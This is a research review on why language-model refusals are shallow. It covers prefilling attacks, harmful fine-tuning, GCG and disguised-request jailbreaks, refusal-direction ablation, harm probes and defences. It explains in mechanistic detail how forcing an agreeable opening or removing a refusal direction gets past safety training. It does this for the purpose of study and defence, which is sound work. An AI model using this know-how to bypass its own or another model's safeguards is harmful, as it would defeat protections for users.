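Suppose the third token of a harmful answer starts with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Once that probability reaches 1 in 10,000, the model almost stops learning the token from that example. But even after the fiftieth token has become 1,000 times more likely, the model still learns it at two thirds of the normal rate. The model can therefore learn the body of a harmful answer but not its opening.

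After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples with this loss, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 4.6% of harmful requests, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. For Gemma the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. The researchers also tried the same resistance at every position, and fine-tuned separate copies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to see whether the model could still learn something useful:

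| Resistance to change in Llama-2-7B-Chat | Attack success rate after harmful examples | Accuracy after training on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| Weak everywhere ($\beta = 0.1$) | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| Strong on the first five tokens, weak after | 4.6% | 37.4% |
| Moderate everywhere ($\beta = 0.5$) | 7.2% | 34.8% |
| Strong everywhere ($\beta = 2$) | 0.5% | 2.1% |

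The second and third rows are the most informative comparison because they differ only in the treatment of the first five tokens. That difference alone accounts for the fall from 86.2% to 4.6%. Strong resistance at every position was even safer, but the model then learned almost no mathematics and lost most of what it could do before.

The headline comparison is slightly unfair because the constrained runs also began with a warmup of ten updates at a reduced learning rate. Without the warmup, the weights are still close to 1 during the first updates, so the constraint comes too late to prevent some of the damage, and the attack success rate was 29.1% rather than 4.6%. The warmup without the constraint did not help, with a rate of 89.4%. In another test, which trained the model to see itself as an absolutely obedient assistant, the rate was 69.6% with the constraint alone, 44.8% with the warmup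 alone, and 8.1% with both.

The experiment supports the second premise because training on harmful answers could change the model's predictions for later tokens almost freely, yet the refusals survived. If refusing depended on predictions throughout the reply, changing most of them should have weakened the refusals more. However, the test requests had no prefilled replies, and a model that still opens with "I cannot" will normally finish the refusal, as the base models did. The result therefore shows that the first tokens are enough to preserve refusals in ordinary use. A model that also had a deeper defence would have produced much the same result, so the evidence against a deeper defence has to come from prefilling.

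How well refusals survive further training depends on more than token position. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, an anonymous conference submission, compares models whose safety data resembled the later training data to different degrees. The models with the most similar safety data had attack success rates up to 10.33 percentage points higher than those with the least similar. This effect is much smaller than that of protecting the first five tokens, but an account based only on token position wouldn't predict it.

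### Models that do not write from left to right

The models discussed so far choose the first token of a reply before any other. Its influence could come from being chosen first, since everything later has to fit it, or from its position at the start of the text, where refusals normally appear.

Diffusion language models make it possible to separate a token's position in the reply from the step at which it is generated. These models start with a reply made entirely of blanks. At each step they predict a token for every blank and keep only some of the predictions, so they can fill in a word in the middle of the reply before the first word. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied two families of these models, LLaDA and Dream, in *Beyond Token Positions*. They found that "sorry" and "can't" were most often the top prediction within the first 8% of steps and the first 2% to 8% of positions.

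They then fixed a sentence in place in a blank 128-token reply before the model generated anything, and varied the sentence's position. The aligned models were given a sentence agreeing to provide the requested steps, while the base models were given an apology and a refusal. The table gives the attack success rate on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests.

| Model and fixed sentence | No sentence | At the start | A quarter in | Halfway | Three quarters in |
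|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA aligned, agreement | 1.29% | 93.93% | 51.12% | 38.34% | 29.71% |
| Dream aligned, agreement | 1.92% | 74.12% | 20.45% | 5.11% | 5.11% |
| LLaDA base, refusal | 86.26% | 7.67% | 35.14% | 35.46% | 41.85% |
| Dream base, refusal | 66.45% | 10.86% | 35.78% | 48.56% | 60.38% |

The effect weakens as the sentence moves towards the end, even though the sentence was there from the beginning of generation in every case. Position therefore matters in its own right, because if only time mattered, the rates in each row would be the same after the first column. Time matters as well, at least for LLaDA, because a sentence three quarters of the way through still raised the aligned model's rate from 1.29% to 29.71%. Dream gives little support for this, since its rise to 5.11% amounts to about 16 harmful replies instead of 6.

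The results for refusals need some caution. Llama Guard judged the responses, and Feng and colleagues found that an inserted refusal can hide harmful content from guard models of this general kind. If Llama Guard has the same weakness, part of the drop in the lower two rows comes from the judge's errors, not from what the models wrote. The results for agreement don't have this problem.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues fixed a single refusal word in place at a chosen step, but only if the word was already the model's top prediction somewhere in the reply. Doing this in the earliest steps made the base models' replies safer, but doing it after the eighth step had almost no effect.

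They also found that in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe replies, a refusal word was the leading prediction at some early position during the process, yet the model fixed one in place in only 4.1% of them. This inclination to refuse lasted about 21 steps on average in safe replies, compared with 7 in unsafe ones. For these models, then, refusal is usually decided early, but over several steps rather than by a single choice at the first token. They studied only two fairly small model families and caution that the findings may not apply to newer diffusion designs.

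### Jailbreaks that change the opening, and those that disguise the request

The fourth premise is that jailbreaks succeed by changing the opening of the reply. Every successful jailbreak trivially changes the opening, because a reply that complies doesn't start with a refusal. Showing that this change makes the attack work requires altering the opening while keeping the request the same. Prefilling does this, so it provides the clearest support for the premise.

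Random sampling can have a similar effect. If someone requests the same answer many times under different sampling settings, a reply may eventually start without a refusal by chance. Qi and colleagues sampled Llama-2-7B-Chat across a wide range of settings and kept its most harmful reply to each HEx-PHI request. That reply was harmful for 54.9% of the requests. A model that is rarely unsafe could still produce this result, since 40 independent attempts with a 2% chance of success each would be enough to reach 55%. But the result does show that a rare slip at the start can be enough to produce a harmful answer, with nothing later in the reply to correct it.

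GCG, the automated search for a string to append to a request, provides less direct evidence. The search tries only to make an agreeable opening more likely, so its successes suggest that a model that starts agreeably tends to go on to comply. GCG succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36.5% of HEx-PHI requests and 65.6% of AdvBench requests. These figures are averages over the best three of ten runs, because the search often fails. The appended string also changes the request, so it could affect how the model interprets the request as well as how the reply starts.

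Attacks that disguise a request are harder to explain this way. One such attack, which presents the request as a programming task, succeeded 82.5% of the time against Llama-2-7B-Chat in Qi and colleagues' tests and 80.5% of the time against LLaMA3-70B-Instruct in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*. The model writes its own opening in this attack, and it may fail to refuse because it hasn't detected that the request is harmful. The attack still succeeded 53.5% of the time after the Llama-2 model was trained further on recovery examples, so shallow refusals can explain only part of the failure.

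Other disguises rarely work on the same models. A cipher-based attack failed against both, and jailbreak prompts collected from the internet succeeded only 3% to 4% of the time. All of these attacks work by changing the request, so their different success rates must depend on something that tests of the first few tokens don't measure, such as whether the model can read the disguised request and how it interprets it.

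## Whether the data or the learning process makes refusals shallow

The third premise of the argument from missing examples is that the gap in safety training data causes models to decide early in a response whether to refuse. The main rival explanation is that, because of how language models learn, training would concentrate on the first tokens of a refusal even without this gap. The two explanations are hard to distinguish because a model that complies after a harmful opening is consistent with both.

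### The case for blaming the data

The strongest argument for the data account is that a model can't be expected to learn to switch from complying to refusing if it has never seen an example. Ordinary safety training includes no refusals that follow a harmful opening, and most pre-training text continues as it began. The lack of examples would also explain why models from different companies fail in the same way, if all their training data lacks them.

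Models refuse many harmful requests that aren't in their training data, so anyone who blames the data for shallow refusals has to explain why this generalisation doesn't extend to replies that have already started harmfully.

An, Kim and Kim (2024) report a case of generalisation in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned four base models on replies without the users' requests. The training data combined 1,000 ordinary replies with 100, 200 or 500 refusals from a public safety dataset. Nothing in this training linked a refusal to a harmful request. A model that had learned only how common refusals are would refuse between 9% and 33% of all requests, including harmless ones.

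The models trained on replies alone refused unsafe requests from four test sets almost as often as models trained on requests and replies together. They needed more refusals in their training data to reach those rates, but they wrongly refused harmless requests about as often as the models trained on pairs. They had evidently learned much about which requests are harmful during pre-training. Pairing refusals with requests therefore seems to matter less than the usual format of safety data would suggest. However, these refusals state the safety rule behind them, so the replies carry some information about what to refuse.

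This is evidence against the simple claim that a model can't do what its examples never show. It is weaker evidence about position, because the models learned what replies look like, and a model that learns this from replies that open with a refusal may also learn that refusals belong at the start. An and colleagues didn't prefill harmful openings, so they didn't test whether the same models could recover from one.

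### Why later refusal tokens teach the model little

Even a base model usually keeps refusing once a reply opens with "I cannot". Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that this leaves the model little to learn from the later tokens of a refusal.

A language model first gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If the correct token has probability $p$ and logit $z$, its loss is $-\log p$, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit is

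$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

The size of the push on that logit is therefore $1 - p$:

| Probability of the correct token | Loss | Size of the gradient on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Suppose a base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.02, and gives a later token 0.98 once the refusal is under way. Training then pushes the first token 49 times as strongly as the later one. Once training has made the opening likely, the model refuses and little loss remains anywhere in the example.

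Lyu and colleagues call the underlying tendency autoregressive consistency. They define a base model as autoregressively consistent on a set of texts if, for every $\epsilon > 0$, each text has a position after which the model always gives the actual next token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$. They assume this holds for both harmful replies and refusals.

Their theorem applies to a base model with this property, trained by supervised fine-tuning or DPO. If the model's predictions change smoothly with its weights and the training steps are small enough, later tokens contribute little to the gradient at every step, and the trained model's predictions at later positions stay within a chosen distance of the base model's. This also holds for replies that have started harmfully. If the base model is nearly certain of the next harmful token, a small change in the weights hardly moves that prediction,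 even when the change makes refusals more likely elsewhere.

### How much the assumptions supply

Replies are finite, so a model can satisfy the definition trivially if the cutoff falls at the end of the reply. The idea is useful only if the model becomes nearly certain early in the reply.

Lyu and colleagues measured this for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful reply. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, as they expected, but levelled off at around 0.5. They consider this high for ordinary language, where many wordings are possible, and say it supports a "soft" version of their assumption.

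The theorem establishes little when the correct token has a probability of only 0.5. Its proof uses a limit on how far the probabilities can move when the logits change. If the correct token's probability is above $1 - \epsilon$, the squared size of that response is less than $2\epsilon$. At a probability of 0.98, the limit is 0.04. At 0.5, it is 1, which adds no restriction because the steps of the proof already show that the squared size is below 1 for any set of probabilities.

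The simpler argument about gradients also weakens. An average probability of 0.5 for later tokens means an average push of 0.5 on the correct token's logit, about half that of an opening token at 0.02. In a refusal with one such opening token and 40 later tokens averaging 0.5, the first token would contribute a push of 0.98 and the later tokens a combined 20. The sum is only a rough guide, because these pushes act on different predictions and may partly cancel when they reach the weights, but it is hard to argue that the later tokens provide almost no training signal.

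The theorem's result also depends heavily on its limit on step size. Doubling the number of training steps halves the largest step allowed, so the total distance the weights can move is capped however long training lasts. Suppose the later tokens start with a probability of 0.98 and we want the theorem to keep later predictions within 0.1 of the base model's. If the same smoothness limits apply to the first tokens, the permitted steps can raise the probability of the first refusal token by at most about 0.33. A token that started at 0.02 would then end no higher than about 0.35, and the model wouldn't refuse reliably. Lyu and colleagues state the smoothness limits only for later positions and assume that training succeeds on the early ones.

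The theorem is therefore best read as showing how refusals could become shallow in an extreme case, where base models are almost certain of every later token and training barely changes the weights. Real models only partly meet these conditions, so the mechanism may contribute to shallow refusals without fully explaining them.

Explaining why the later words of a refusal change little does not explain why a model fails to recover from a harmful opening. Even if the fortieth token of a refusal produced a large gradient, it would teach the model to continue a refusal already under way. To learn to start a refusal after a harmful opening, the model needs gradients from responses that begin that way, which ordinary refusal examples never supply.

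Lyu and colleagues also tested what happens when a short harmful passage appears partway through a refusal. In more than 75% of cases, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-it continued without returning to refusal wording. This is good evidence that models tend to continue whatever came most recently, even after a safe start. But it doesn't favour the learning account over the data account, because ordinary safety data also lack examples of a model abandoning harmful text partway through a reply.

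### Other accounts of a fading gradient

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, 2025) also attribute shallow refusals to gradients that weaken along the reply, but they explain the weakening differently. They argue that early tokens have shorter chains of dependence behind them, and that they influence every later prediction, so the weights responsible for them receive gradient from many terms of the loss.

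Neither reason is very convincing for these language models. They are transformers, which apply the same weights at every position, and the loss on the hundredth token passes back through as many layers as the loss on the first. If late tokens were generally hard to train, long mathematical solutions should also be hard to teach by fine-tuning. Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size at each position, but their evidence comes from other quantities, including the decline in KL divergence along the reply.

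One of those quantities is the number of "base-favored tokens", to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. In harmful contexts there were about 45 near the start of the reply and 35 after the fifteenth token, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. The paper interprets these tokens as signs of incomplete safety training. But each model's probabilities add up to 1, so if the two models differ, there must be some tokens of this kind. Alignment has also made these tokens less likely, which could equally mean that the training worked. Most of them were punctuation, formatting and common words.

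Their intervention during generation is more informative. At each step they compared the logits of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with those of its base model and lowered the logits of tokens that the base model favoured, in proportion to the difference. With the first four tokens of the reply prefilled, this cut the attack success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%. Because the method exaggerates differences that alignment has already produced, its success suggests that safety training had shifted the model's predictions after a harmful opening in the right direction, but too weakly. This counts against the view that training on ordinary data leaves those predictions unchanged, although Meta hasn't disclosed all the data used to train the model.

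Bach and colleagues then built a similar correction into the weights. Their training lowers the logits of the 100 most base-favoured tokens at positions inside harmful replies, while the model also imitates a teacher that exaggerates the aligned model's differences from the base. They used 330 harmful requests with harmful replies, plus school mathematics problems to preserve ordinary ability. Some of their prefilling results look contradictory until we separate what each one compares:

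| Test | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full-length prefixes, no prior damage | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before their training | 90.1% |
| | The same model after their training | 14.8% |
| Repair after ordinary fine-tuning | Model repaired with their method | 44.5% |
| | Models using three rival methods | 69.3% to 73.4% |
| | Comparison labelled as the base model | 47.4% |

The repair test applies the method to an aligned model after fine-tuning on harmless instructions has weakened its refusals. The three rival methods constrain the fine-tuning itself to protect refusals, so their models don't get the same extra training on harmful replies afterwards. The method's advantage of 25 to 29 percentage points may therefore come from that extra training rather than from a better theory of what makes refusals shallow.

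The "base" figure of 47.4% almost certainly belongs to the aligned model before the harmless fine-tuning, not to a pre-trained model. In a companion test, the model with the same label gave harmful replies to only 1.4% of plain requests, which would be remarkable without safety training. The 47.4% is also nearly identical to the 47.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four prefilled tokens. The repaired model, at 44.5%, is therefore about as weak as the original aligned model, so the repair restored what the harmless fine-tuning had removed but didn't make refusals deep.

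The fall from 90.1% to 14.8% is a much larger improvement. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct improved less, from 85.9% to 44.3%. In both cases, though, the training included positions inside harmful replies that ordinary refusal examples don't contain. We would therefore expect these gains whether shallow refusals came from weak gradients or from missing contexts.

In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) proves that gradient-based alignment concentrates on the token positions that decide whether a reply is harmful and vanishes beyond them. The intuition is that a score for a whole reply can train only the tokens that could still change that score. If a judge will call a reply harmful whatever follows its first 20 tokens, no choice of the twenty-first can improve the score, but that token matters again if the judge gives credit for a late refusal. On this view, the scoring rule helps determine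 how deep refusals go, so adding examples might do little unless developers also reward late refusals.

### Changing depth without changing the data

If the data alone determined how deep refusals go, two models trained on the same examples should have equally shallow refusals. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) provide a good test in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They trained models by DPO on the same safety preference pairs but varied how training used them.

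The method ranks the pairs by difficulty. A pair counts as easy if the model's answer before training is closer in meaning to the safe reply than to the harmful one. Training runs in three stages, from the easiest third of the pairs to the hardest, and each stage starts with its easier pairs and gradually adds the harder ones. Between stages, the current model replaces the frozen copy that DPO uses for comparison. The starting models were versions of Llama-3, Qwen3 and Yi-1.5 from which other people had removed the built-in refusals.

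These are the success rates of prefilling attacks, averaged over three training runs for the trained models:

| Training on the same pairs | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 88.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary DPO | 41.6% | 60.0% | 34.2% |
| DPO with harder pairs admitted gradually | 35.4% | 44.6% | 19.6% |
| DPO in three stages, updating the frozen copy | 36.9% | 43.0% | 24.9% |
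| Gradual admission and updates together | 29.1% | 23.5% | 15.3% |

Ordinary DPO already made a large difference, though none of its training pairs showed a harmful opening followed by a refusal. The combined method reduced the rates further, most of all for Qwen3. Extra training can't explain the gains, because every method used the same number of training steps, except that Yi received slightly fewer under the combined method.

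Kumar and colleagues also measured how much less likely each token of a harmful reply had become. Between positions 20 and 100, the average fall in log-probability was 3.3 after ordinary DPO, which makes a typical token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 after their method, which makes it about 8,100 times less likely. These averages may depend heavily on a minority of tokens with very large falls. Even so, ordinary DPO clearly changed predictions deep in the reply, which is hard to reconcile with Lyu and colleagues' conclusion that it leaves later positions close to the starting model. Real training can move the weights much further than Lyu and colleagues' theorem allows.

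Updating the frozen copy may help because it counteracts the slowdown in DPO's learning that Zhao and colleagues identified. Replacing that copy with the current model resets the comparison, so the next stage starts with the full learning signal. Kumar and colleagues saw the gap between safe and harmful replies jump at the start of each new stage, which fits this explanation. But each new stage also introduced the harder pairs, which could also explain the jump.

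These results refute the strict version of the third premise, that the composition of the data fixes the depth of refusals. They don't show that ordinary refusals would be enough with better training, because every pair included a full harmful reply, which gave the models direct practice at making harmful tokens less likely late in a reply. Even then, the attacks succeeded 15% to 29% of the time.

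### An experiment that would separate the causes

Recovery examples, which put a refusal after a harmful opening, should help whether the data or the learning process makes refusals shallow. After a harmful opening, a model might give the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.001. A recovery example then produces a gradient of magnitude 0.999 on that word's logit, no matter how likely the model already is to refuse at the start of a response. Recovery examples therefore supply both the missing context and the missing gradient, so we can't use their success to determine which account is right.

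The two accounts disagree mainly about whether training on more ordinary refusals could ever be enough to fix shallow refusals. If Lyu and colleagues are right, it couldn't, because each new refusal soon becomes easy for the model, which then learns little more from it. If the data is the cause, a larger and more varied set might lead a model to generalise from refusing at the start of a response to refusing later, much as An and colleagues' models learned to connect refusals and requests that they had never seen together.

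A clean test would start several training runs from one base model, with the same loss, the same number of updates and the same harmful requests. The refusals would have the same wording in every run, and only their position would differ:

| Training run | Text before the refusal |
|---|---|
| Early refusals | None |
| Late refusals after harmless text | A neutral introduction of varying length |
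| Late refusals after harmful text | A harmful opening of the same lengths, excluded from the loss |

An extra run would use early refusals for ten times as many different requests and continue training until the results stopped improving. Researchers would record the gradient at each position during training and test the model by prefilling harmful openings of several lengths, including some longer than any used in training. They would also need to check for over-refusal, since a model that had simply learned to interrupt its responses, harmful or not, would look safe on these tests.

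If the run with ten times as many early refusals closed most of the gap, that would be strong evidence against the learning account. If it didn't, and its gradients shrank as the refusals' opening words became likely, that would support the account. If late refusals after harmless text worked nearly as well as those after harmful text, the important omission from the data would be late refusals in general, and developers might not need harmful text in their training replies. If late refusals worked only after harmful text, the model would need to see examples that switch from harmful text to a refusal.

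The nearest existing comparison comes from Lyu and colleagues' tests of their own defence. They trained copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same 256 harmful requests and refusals, with the same form of loss, but placed a 50-token harmful opening before the refusal in only one version. When they prefilled 25 harmful tokens, attacks succeeded 75.3% of the time after training on ordinary refusals and 3.8% after training on refusals that followed harmful openings. This large difference is strong evidence that the context before a refusal matters. But the model had already learned to refuse at the start, so it could learn little more from ordinary refusals under either explanation. We also can't tell from only 256 requests what a much larger set would do. And Lyu and colleagues counted any continuation without a refusal phrase in its next 50 tokens as a successful attack, which may overstate how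 often the model trained on ordinary refusals failed.

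## Recognising a harmful request and refusing it

A model that continues a harmful reply may have failed to recognise that the request was harmful, or it may have recognised the harm and failed to refuse. Which failure occurred affects what training data should contain. A model that doesn't recognise the harm needs examples of many kinds of harm, while one that only fails to act on what it recognises needs to learn that it can still refuse after starting a reply. Because both failures produce the same text, researchers have looked for the difference in the numbers that models compute as they read and write.

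### Linear probes and the refusal direction

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers set the weights using labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. If the probe sorts new requests correctly, the activations contain information about harm, although the model may not use it.

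A direction in activation space is another list of numbers of the same length, which researchers can add to the activations or remove from them to see how the model's behaviour changes. The usual way to find one is to average the activations for harmful requests, do the same for harmless requests, and subtract:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Adding $r$ to the activations of a harmless request makes them more like those of a typical harmful one. To remove the direction from activations $x$, researchers first scale $r$ to length 1, written $\hat r$, and then compute

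$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

Suppose each token is represented by only two numbers, $\hat r$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $x$ is (2, 1). The component of $x$ along $\hat r$ is 2, so removing it leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component in that direction.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights and found one direction in each that controlled refusal. Removing it at every layer and token made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma-7B-IT declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

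We can't tell from these experiments whether the direction represents harm or refusal. The models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages could reflect either or both. Adding the direction may have made yoga register as harmful, or it may have triggered a refusal that the model then made up a reason for.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later compared 11 categories of refusal and found a different direction for each, but adding any of them has much the same effect on how often the model refuses harmful and harmless requests.

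*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals on safety grounds with refusals for lack of knowledge. For example, a model might decline to find a phone number because it belongs to a private person or because the person is fictional, and only the first case involves harm. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Much of what makes a model refuse therefore seems not to be specific to harm. The two kinds differed more clearly in later layers, which Son and colleagues interpret as the model first committing to a refusal and then specifying the grounds. They kept only prompts that all six models handled correctly, so these results may not hold for borderline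 cases.

### Recognition without refusal, and refusal without recognition

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence for a separation. They read the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct at two points before the reply: the last token of the user's request, and the last of the special tokens that follow the request and open the assistant's turn.

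When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the special tokens they resembled those for requests it accepts. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The special tokens also seem to help produce the refusal, since omitting them reduced Llama-3's refusal rate on AdvBench from 96.0% to 58.9%.

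To test whether the harm direction and the refusal direction have different effects, Zhao, Huang and colleagues followed each request with a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. For harmless requests, adding the harm direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If both directions simply made the model more likely to refuse, they should have had the same effect.

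The two directions were also nearly unrelated in Llama-2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, but this is weaker evidence. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) found a similarly low value in another model and at first concluded that refusal depends on something separate from harm. Kwon withdrew that interpretation after finding that refusals of harmless requests with alarming words had exaggerated the difference. In a controlled comparison, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59% of such requests, although a probe gave them an average harm score of only 0.23 out of 1. It refused every harmful request, with or without alarming words.

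Some jailbreaks do make it harder for a model to recognise harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues used the harm reading to classify jailbreak requests that each model had failed to refuse. They detected harm in at least 91% of those that used a computer-generated string, but in only 41.6% to 75.0% of those reworded to persuade the model. This helps explain why attacks that disguise a request can succeed even against models with more training on recovery examples.

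### What prefilling changes

Kwon applied the same distinction to prefilling, starting four small chat models' replies to harmful requests from AdvBench with a short agreeable opening. A linear probe scored each request from 0 to 1 using the activations at the last token of the prompt.

| Model | Refusal rate, no prefilling | Refusal rate, prefilled | Average harm score of requests answered under prefilling |
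|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.981 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.958 |
| Phi-3-mini-3.8B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.907 |

The smallest Qwen model answered 97 of 100 harmful requests under prefilling, though the probe scored those requests as high as the ones the model normally refuses. The probe gave harmless requests an average score of 0.055.

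Part of this result was guaranteed, because a language model computes each token's activations only from that token and the ones before it. The prefilled words come after the prompt, so they can't change the activations at the prompt's last token, and the probe must give the same score with or without them. The experiment does show that the score was high, even for requests that the model then answered.

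Kwon also tested a weaker opening, which produced 41 refusals and 29 answers. Higher harm scores were moderately associated with refusal in this test. Given one refused and one answered request, the probe scored the refused one higher 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. A strong opening seems to override the harm signal, which still has some influence when the opening is weaker.

The probe gave AdvBench requests, which are plainly worded like those used to fit it, an average score of 0.97. Unsafe requests from XSTest, which are worded differently, averaged only 0.49. A company could use such a probe to screen prompts, and prefilling wouldn't affect it, but the probe might miss many harmful requests in other styles.

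### Restoring the harm signal

A probe can find information that doesn't affect the model's behaviour, so Kwon also changed the activations directly. Kwon added the harm direction at different positions in the prefilled replies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, covering the prefilled words and the 18 tokens that followed, and counted refusals over 100 requests.

Restoring the signal over the first half of these positions brought refusals back to 42%, about the same as the 41% from restoring it throughout. Restoring it over the second half brought them back to only 6%, even at double strength, and restoring it only at the start of the reply brought them to 9%. Restoring it only at the tokens the model wrote after the prefilled words recovered at most 3%, so the important positions included the prefilled words themselves.

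The harm signal can therefore influence refusal, but more than half of the requests still didn't lead to a refusal. Some of the recovery also came from disruption alone. When Kwon used separate requests to find and test the direction, it brought refusals back to 42%, while random directions of the same size brought them back to 13%.

Kwon's second intervention worked better. It added the average difference between the model's activations when refusing normally and when complying after prefilling to the model's activations early in the reply. Refusals on new requests rose from about 0% to 74%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. However, Kwon recorded the refusal activations after the model had started writing its refusals, so the intervention may restore a refusal in progress more than it restores recognition of harm.

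### Ordinary continuation in a base model

The prefilled words could suppress what the model learned in safety training, or they could just make similar text more likely to follow. To test which, Kwon blocked attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses earlier tokens, from the first few tokens the model wrote to the prefilled words. Refusals in Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 3% to 24%. When Kwon instead blocked the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, the refusal rate was 1%.

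The same intervention on the base model, which has no safety training to suppress, reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. In the 7-billion-weight base model, the rate fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% for the control. The prefilled words therefore seem to work mainly because the model tends to continue the text it is given, which Lyu and colleagues call autoregressive consistency. Safety training affects what the model does when the prefilled words have less influence. Kwon found that the aligned model then shifted probability towards refusal words about eight times as strongly as the base model did.

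This is the work of one independent researcher, who ran the full set of interventions on only two small models. Prefilling also reduced refusals in models with 7 billion and 14 billion weights, but blocking attention didn't reliably restore refusals in the aligned 7-billion-weight model. Kwon counted refusals by searching for fixed phrases, which can mistake an evasive answer for compliance. A check of 50 prefilled replies from the smallest Qwen model found harmful content in 45 of the 48 that contained no refusal phrase, so this error can't explain the main result. It matters more for the experiments that restored the harm signal, where many of the replies not counted as refusals were harmless evasions, so the refusal count understated the benefit.

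### Reopening the assistant's turn

Zhang and colleagues propose Any-Depth Alignment, a defence that tries to make an aligned model use its existing ability to refuse. At regular intervals, software makes a temporary copy of the conversation, including the reply so far, and inserts the special tokens that normally open an assistant's turn. The model then writes up to 20 more tokens. If they contain a refusal, the software shows the refusal to the user and stops the original reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and lets the reply continue.

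The method needs no further training. It returns the model to the start of a turn, where it learned to refuse during safety training, but with the harmful text now in its context. The model still decides whether to refuse at the start of a turn, so the method works around refusal position bias without removing it.

A second version doesn't wait for the model to write a refusal. It applies a linear probe to the activations at the inserted tokens and stops the reply if the probe detects harm. Zhang and colleagues fitted the probe on about 30,000 labelled conversations without changing the model. These are their results for Gemma-2-9B after a harmful prefix of 500 tokens, along with the rates at which each method flagged harmless XSTest requests:

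| Method | Refusals, AdvBench | Refusals, HEx-PHI | Harmless XSTest requests refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified aligned model | 0.4% | 1.3% | 14.0% |
| Asking the model whether its reply was harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 20.6% |
| Granite Guardian, a separate guard model | 99.6% | 95.6% | 8.6% |
| Reopening the turn and letting the model write | 90.8% | 79.2% | 6.2% |
| Reopening the turn and using a probe | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.4% |

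The 14.0% is the model's own over-refusal rate, whereas the figures below it count only interventions by the added checks. A user would still encounter the model's own refusals, so the probe doesn't reduce over-refusal to 0.4%.

Letting the model write gives better evidence than the probe that aligned models can already recognise harm in their own replies, because it involves no further training, whereas the probe learned from labelled conversations which information in the activations to use. Letting the model write also raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate above 95% after a 500-token prefix. It worked less well on a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training, even though the probe still detected nearly all the harm. That model apparently had the information but was less likely to refuse.

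Each probe check takes about 25 milliseconds and uses 2 to 3 megabytes of memory, compared with nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes for a separate guard model reading a 10,000-token reply. Some harmful text may still reach the user between checks. The probe also needs access to the model's activations, which commercial interfaces may not provide. Anyone running an open model can turn the checks off.

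### Building several ways to refuse

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong train models so that refusal doesn't depend on one direction. They describe existing models as fail-open, like an electric lock that opens when the power fails. These models may have several refusal directions, but removing one is often enough to make them comply with harmful requests.

The training first finds a direction in the model's activations that the model needs in order to refuse. It removes that direction and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds another direction and trains the model again with both removed, and so on for ten rounds. The data consist of 5,000 harmful requests with the model's own refusals and 4,700 harmless requests with helpful replies. None of the refusals follows a harmful prefix.

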